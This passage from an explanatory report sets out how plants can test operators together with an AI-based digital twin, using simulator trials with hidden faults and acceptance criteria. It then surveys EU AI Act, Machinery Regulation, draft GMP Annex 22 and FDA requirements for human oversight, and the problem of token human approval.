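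In the cooling pump example, the analyst and an operator who had dealt with such a failure would draw a timeline of the night it happened. At each decision, the analyst would ask what the operator noticed first, what else could have explained it, what information was missing, and what a beginner would have got wrong. After several such interviews across day and night shifts, the team could write down what each decision requires.

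| Decision | What the operator needs to know | What the twin should supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is something wrong? | Whether the cooling valve is further open than usual | The opening expected for this stage of growth |
| What is the cause? | Whether other evidence fits a weak pump | Oxygen use, the second thermometer and the neighbouring tank, side by side |
| Is there time to start the spare pump? | How soon the tank will pass its limit | A forecast with a range |
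| Did it work? | How the tank should respond | The expected temperature over the next ten minutes |

The last column sets requirements for the model as well as the screen. A team that only wanted to forecast drug concentration accurately might never have modelled the cooling valve.

Interviews can miss what experts do without noticing, and memories of a fault change over time. Analysts should therefore also watch operators handle a similar fault in a simulator, where eye tracking can help. Shahab and colleagues describe a fixation-to-importance ratio, which relates how much people look at a source of information to how important it is. A low ratio for the cooling valve would suggest displaying its data more prominently.

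### Prototyping with the people who will use it

Next, operators try rough versions before anyone writes the final software. The first can be paper sketches, and later ones a simple screen that replays data from a past disturbance. The team gives the operator a task, such as deciding whether to cut the feed, and watches where the task goes wrong.

The lead-time tool mentioned earlier, which predicts how long quality-control work on a drug will take, shows why this matters. Production planners found the first interface so unintuitive that they needed a manual. The developers used feedback from users to build further prototypes, and the later interface was easier to learn. According to Shahab and colleagues, users' trust in the tool also depended on understanding its inputs and how it calculated lead times, and on having its components discussed with them.

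This case is encouraging, but the stakes were low, and an interface that people learn quickly may still lead them to accept bad predictions.

Small tests find common problems quickly. If a third of operators would misread a display, the chance that at least one of five testers does so is

1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87%

If one operator in 20 would misread a screen, a test with five operators has only a 23% chance of revealing the problem. Five testers are therefore too few for the final safety check, though they are a reasonable number for each early version. The team should bring in new testers for later versions, because operators who helped to design a screen already know what it means. At least one person at each test needs the authority to change the model, or the operators' comments will affect only how the screen looks.

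### Hiding faults in the trial

A prototype that works well with correct data may still fail when the twin is wrong. The plant can test for this on a simulator by secretly introducing faults, such as a drifting thermometer, a frozen signal, a wrong setting or a cooling surface that transfers less heat than the model assumes. Someone outside the design team should choose the faults, to avoid the weakness of the formaldehyde experiment, whose researchers tested their adviser on the same three scenarios they had built it around.

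Operators should keep handling their usual work during the trial, including phone calls and a second tank, because people check automation less when they are busy. The trial should be set up so that most of the twin's recommendations are right. To tell whether the twin helped, the plant also needs results from operators who face the same disturbances without it.

Suppose the plant wants evidence that operators miss fewer than one fault in five. If they missed one in five, they would have only a 4.4% chance of catching 14 in a row, so 14 straight catches would be fairly convincing. If the plant allows one miss, it needs 22 faults. With one fault in each two-hour session, and another 22 sessions without the twin, the test takes 88 hours of operators' time. Even at $100 an hour, this costs $8,800, about a third of the lower figure for an average deviation. Building a good simulator costs much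 more, but a plant may already have one for training.

A test should report how operators handle their first fault separately from how they handle later ones. In the life-support experiment, students who had never seen the aid fail mostly overlooked its first miss but caught the second. An operator on a quiet night shift is more like those students before the first miss than after it. Each operator has only one first encounter, so a plant that needs 14 but has 12 operators would have to borrow operators from a sister plant or accept weaker evidence.

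### Accepting the operator and the model together

Finally, the plant decides whether the twin is good enough to use. It should set the criteria before the trial, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results, and they should apply to the operators and the model as a team. For the bioreactor, they might look like this:

| What the plant measures | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that operators follow | No more than 1 in 22 |
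| Right recommendations that operators reject | No more than 5% |
| Disturbances that operators control in time | At least as many as without the twin, for every type of fault |
| Control after the twin switches off mid-disturbance | At least as good as before the twin arrived |

The numbers are only examples, and a reactor that could explode would need much stricter ones than a tank of bacteria. The third criterion applies to each type of fault separately because a twin that helps with nine common faults but makes operators miss a rare, dangerous one could look like an improvement on average.

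If the team fails, the pattern of failures suggests what to change. If operators never looked at the reading that would have exposed the fault, the display is the first thing to check. If they looked but drew the wrong conclusion, they may need a better explanation or more practice. If they understood the problem but ran out of time, the twin may have too much authority, and the plant could limit it to recommending actions. If none of these changes works for a dangerous fault, the plant needs an automatic trip.

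The result applies only to the version the operators tested. An update that makes the model more accurate can make its remaining errors rarer and harder to notice, so the plant should repeat at least the trials with hidden faults after each major update.

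## What the rules require of human oversight in factories

Plants that test their operators and digital twin together do so mostly by choice, but the law is beginning to require something similar for some twins. The broadest rules are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, but for AI in factory equipment they start only in August 2028. Drug plants must also follow rules on manufacturing practice, and the European version of those rules for AI is still a draft.

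### When a twin counts as high-risk

The AI Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A soft sensor trained on past batches clearly qualifies, but a twin built only from equations that engineers wrote may not. An AI component of factory equipment is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU safety laws and is of a kind that needs an outside assessment before sale. These laws include those on machinery, pressure equipment and gas appliances. Makers who follow published standards can sometimes do without the outside assessor, but the component is still high-risk.

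The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified what a safety component is. A component can qualify because its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or because its failure would endanger health and safety. Even software that only optimises performance qualifies if its failure could hurt someone.

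The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples similar to systems in a process plant. An AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown is a safety component because of its purpose. One that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently doesn't have a safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could start a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Malfunctions include wrong outputs, drift and delay. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and a purely financial loss doesn't count.

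A twin's classification therefore depends partly on the equipment around it. If bad advice about a reactor's feed could cause a thermal runaway, the twin is probably a safety component. If an independent trip would stop the feed first, the maker can argue that bad advice would cause only financial loss. This gives plants another reason to install good trips, although the draft sets no standard for how reliable a trip must be. It would be harder to argue that the operator's approval makes the twin safe, because the Act's rules on oversight expressly cover high-risk systems that only give recommendations.

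### Later dates, and a separate route for machinery

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists individually, including some monitoring of workers |
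| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as pressure equipment, and matching rules for machinery |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. In 2029 a plant could therefore buy a twin that had never met the high-risk requirements, if the maker sold the first unit before August 2028. It is unclear how much a twin could retrain or rebuild its own model before this counted as a significant design change.

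The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's list where very little of the Act applies directly, so that manufacturers would not face overlapping rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than removing them, but notes that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

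The employer's duties in Article 26 may no longer apply after the move. The Commission has to carry over the articles on the system's design, the maker's quality management and logs, and monitoring after sale, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. A plant with high-risk AI in a robot cell may therefore have fewer specific duties than one with similar AI on a pressure vessel, though general workplace safety law applies to both.

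### What the maker and the employer must do

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

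Stopping a twin safely is hard because the reaction continues after the twin is switched off. Suppose a twin that controls the feed has raised it from 4 to 5 litres an hour when the operator switches it off. If the controller holds the last value, the feed stays at the rate the operator distrusted. The maker has to define a safer fallback, such as returning to 4 litres an hour, and the right fallback may depend on whether the reactor is being heated or cooled.

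Article 14 also names automation bias, but it requires only that the maker enable people to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may achieve little, since in the life-support experiment a warning that the aid could fail did not stop most people from following its wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the bias also depends on a system's design and the conditions in which people use it. Because the employer controls many of those conditions, the paper calls for technical standards that draw on research into the bias and hold both makers and employers accountable.

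The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the employer's duties. An employer must follow the maker's instructions for the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system.

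The words "authority" and "support" could matter a good deal in practice. An operator lacks authority if they need a manager's permission to reject a set point, and arguably lacks support if they are also looking after three other tanks during an alarm flood.

Plants must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not a system is high-risk. The Omnibus softened this duty, and employers do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

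A plant can take on the maker's duties without writing any software. For example, it might buy a twin that only gives advice, then connect it to the controller so that it changes set points by itself. If this makes the twin high-risk, the plant becomes its legal provider. The original maker must then cooperate and disclose known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that the product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. A plant should check for that restriction before buying.

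### Machines that keep learning

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets specific rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and space of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the maker must be able to show this data to authorities for a year. An outside body must assess any safety function that relies on self-evolving machine learning.

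Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless carts, also need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely and stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. Fixed machines don't need this function, but most need an emergency stop. The stop must stay in force until somebody deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

These rules suit a robot arm better than a production process, because engineers can put a fence around an arm. The nearest equivalent to a fence for a twin that adjusts a filling line would be fixed limits in the PLC that retraining the twin cannot change. Stopping a process also needs more thought when a half-finished product is in the machine.

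### Which models may make decisions about medicines

Drug plants in the EU follow a guide to good manufacturing practice, and the proposed Annex 22 would be its first annex on AI. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025. According to Scilife, a software company, European inspectors aimed to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The annex was still a draft on 17 November 2026, when the newsletter Pharmaceutical Online published *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

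The draft covers models trained on data. If a use is critical, meaning that it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the model must be static and deterministic. A static model does not learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same inputs. A forecast with a range around it can meet this requirement if the range is also reproducible. The requirement excludes language models and twins that retrain themselves during production from critical uses.

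Some twins are harder to classify. A state estimator may adjust a constant in the model, such as how well the cooling surface transfers heat, each time it receives a temperature reading. An inspector could reasonably call this learning, even if engineers might call it a correction.

The exclusions may be dropped. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing them and scheduled a workshop on the annex for summer 2026. It also reports that many respondents to the consultation wanted limits based on how critical a use is rather than bans on particular technologies.

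The draft is more specific than the AI Act about human review. A plant may test a model less thoroughly if an operator makes the final decision, but it must then define the operator's responsibility and keep records of the reviews. It must also monitor the operator's training and performance, as it would for any other manual process. The operator may have to check every output under a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the plant has tested the model.

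The monitoring is a good idea, but the reduced testing is risky because people often miss errors made by an aid that is usually right.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concentrates on what a model is used for. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks how much the model influences a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. If a twin's estimate of purity is the only evidence for releasing a batch, both the influence and the consequences are high. If a laboratory also tests the batch, the model has less influence and needs less evidence to support it.

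A second FDA draft from the same month covers process models that predict the quality of material during production. The agency had not yet identified a model whose assumptions were shown to stay valid throughout production, so it advised plants not to rely on a process model alone. It recommends also testing the material or monitoring the process directly, which is a sensible response to model-plant mismatch.

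In the United States, older, binding regulations require human review. Every drug plant must have a quality unit with the authority to approve or reject materials and products and to review production records for errors. Automated equipment can replace one of the two people who normally carry out and check certain steps, such as weighing an ingredient, but a person still has to check that the equipment did the step properly. A twin can therefore supply evidence for a decision to release a drug, but the quality unit remains responsible for that decision.

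### Legal limits on monitoring operators

The AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the Act, fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban does not cover a camera that only detects drowsiness. It is less clear whether the ban covers detecting stress. In its February 2025 guidance on banned practices, the Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly. The exception applies to protecting life and health, not property, and does not allow general monitoring of stress at work.

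The robot system described earlier slowed its arm when the operator's pupils widened, which it treated as a sign of sudden stress. If this counts as emotion recognition, its maker would have a reasonable case for the exception, because the arm could injure the operator. An employer that sent managers a weekly chart of each operator's stress would have a much weaker case.

Monitoring that the ban does not cover may still be high-risk. From December 2027, this category includes AI that evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, or allocates tasks according to their individual behaviour or traits. This could include a fatigue monitor that reassigns work, or software that scores operators in a simulator. EU data protection law also applies. Regulators doubt that workers can usually give valid consent to monitoring, because it is hard to refuse an employer.

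### Applying the rules to one reactor

In the earlier example, two liquids combine in a reactor and give off heat. A twin trained on past batches recommends a set point for the feed, and the operator enters it by hand. Unless it qualifies for the exemption for older systems, the twin will probably be high-risk from August 2028 if the vessel is pressure equipment of a type that needs an outside assessment, too much feed could cause a runaway, and no independent trip would reliably prevent one.

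The AI Act sets the duties but mostly leaves open how to show that a company has met them. The evidence could look like this:

| What they have to show | Evidence from the maker | Evidence from the plant |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can recognise the twin's limits | The range of the training data, shown beside present values | Results from exercises outside that range |
| The operator can resist wrong advice | Trials with hidden faults | The same trials with its own crews and normal workload |
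| The operator can refuse or stop the twin | A tested fallback for each stage of the reaction | A written rule that no manager's permission is needed |
| Investigators can reconstruct a decision | Automatic logs of inputs, advice and model version | Logs kept for at least six months |
| The workers know about the system | Instructions that explain its purpose and risks | Notice to workers and their representatives |

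The maker also needs a risk assessment, technical documentation, and evidence of accuracy and cybersecurity. If the reactor makes a drug ingredient, draft Annex 22 would also require a model that does not change during use, independent test data, and records of the operator's reviews.

If the plant installs a trip that makes it implausible that the twin's bad advice could cause a runaway, the twin may no longer be high-risk, and providing most of this evidence would become voluntary. The law on hazardous sites would still apply. Testing whether operators catch wrong advice would still be worthwhile, because trips can fail.

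### The person who only clicks "approve"

Critics argue that companies can satisfy rules on human oversight by adding a person who has no effect on the outcome. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, says in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it. IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists that published the article, also reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

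The wording of the AI Act leaves room for human oversight that is ineffective in practice. Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, and Article 26 requires the plant to monitor the AI system but does not expressly require it to measure how well the overseer performs. A plant could give a qualified operator a training certificate and a "stop" button, but also send the operator far more recommendations than anyone has time to check. Such an arrangement may be worse than openly automatic control, because managers may rely on a check that isn't happening and blame the operator after an accident.

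Data protection regulators have answered a similar objection about automated decisions on people, such as credit refusals. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and do not accept a token human step. The draft of Annex 22 goes further and would require the plant to monitor the quality of the review. Safety regulators already do something similar for alarms, requiring a plant that claims its operators are unusually reliable to support that claim.

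Complying with the AI Act depends largely on technical standards, most of which are still in development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that companies can use to demonstrate compliance, and it covers quality management. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on putting Article 14 into practice.

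Logs can reveal the most obvious cases of operators approving recommendations without checking them. If a proper check takes three minutes, an operator who approves 20 recommendations in ten minutes can have properly checked at most three. Slow approval is much weaker evidence that the operator did check, since they may have spent the time on something else.

A future standard could require plants to measure how often operators catch hidden errors. The maker could supply the test faults, and the employer could run the test on an ordinary shift's workload. Makers could fairly object to being solely responsible for the result, because it depends on workload and staffing, which they do not control.
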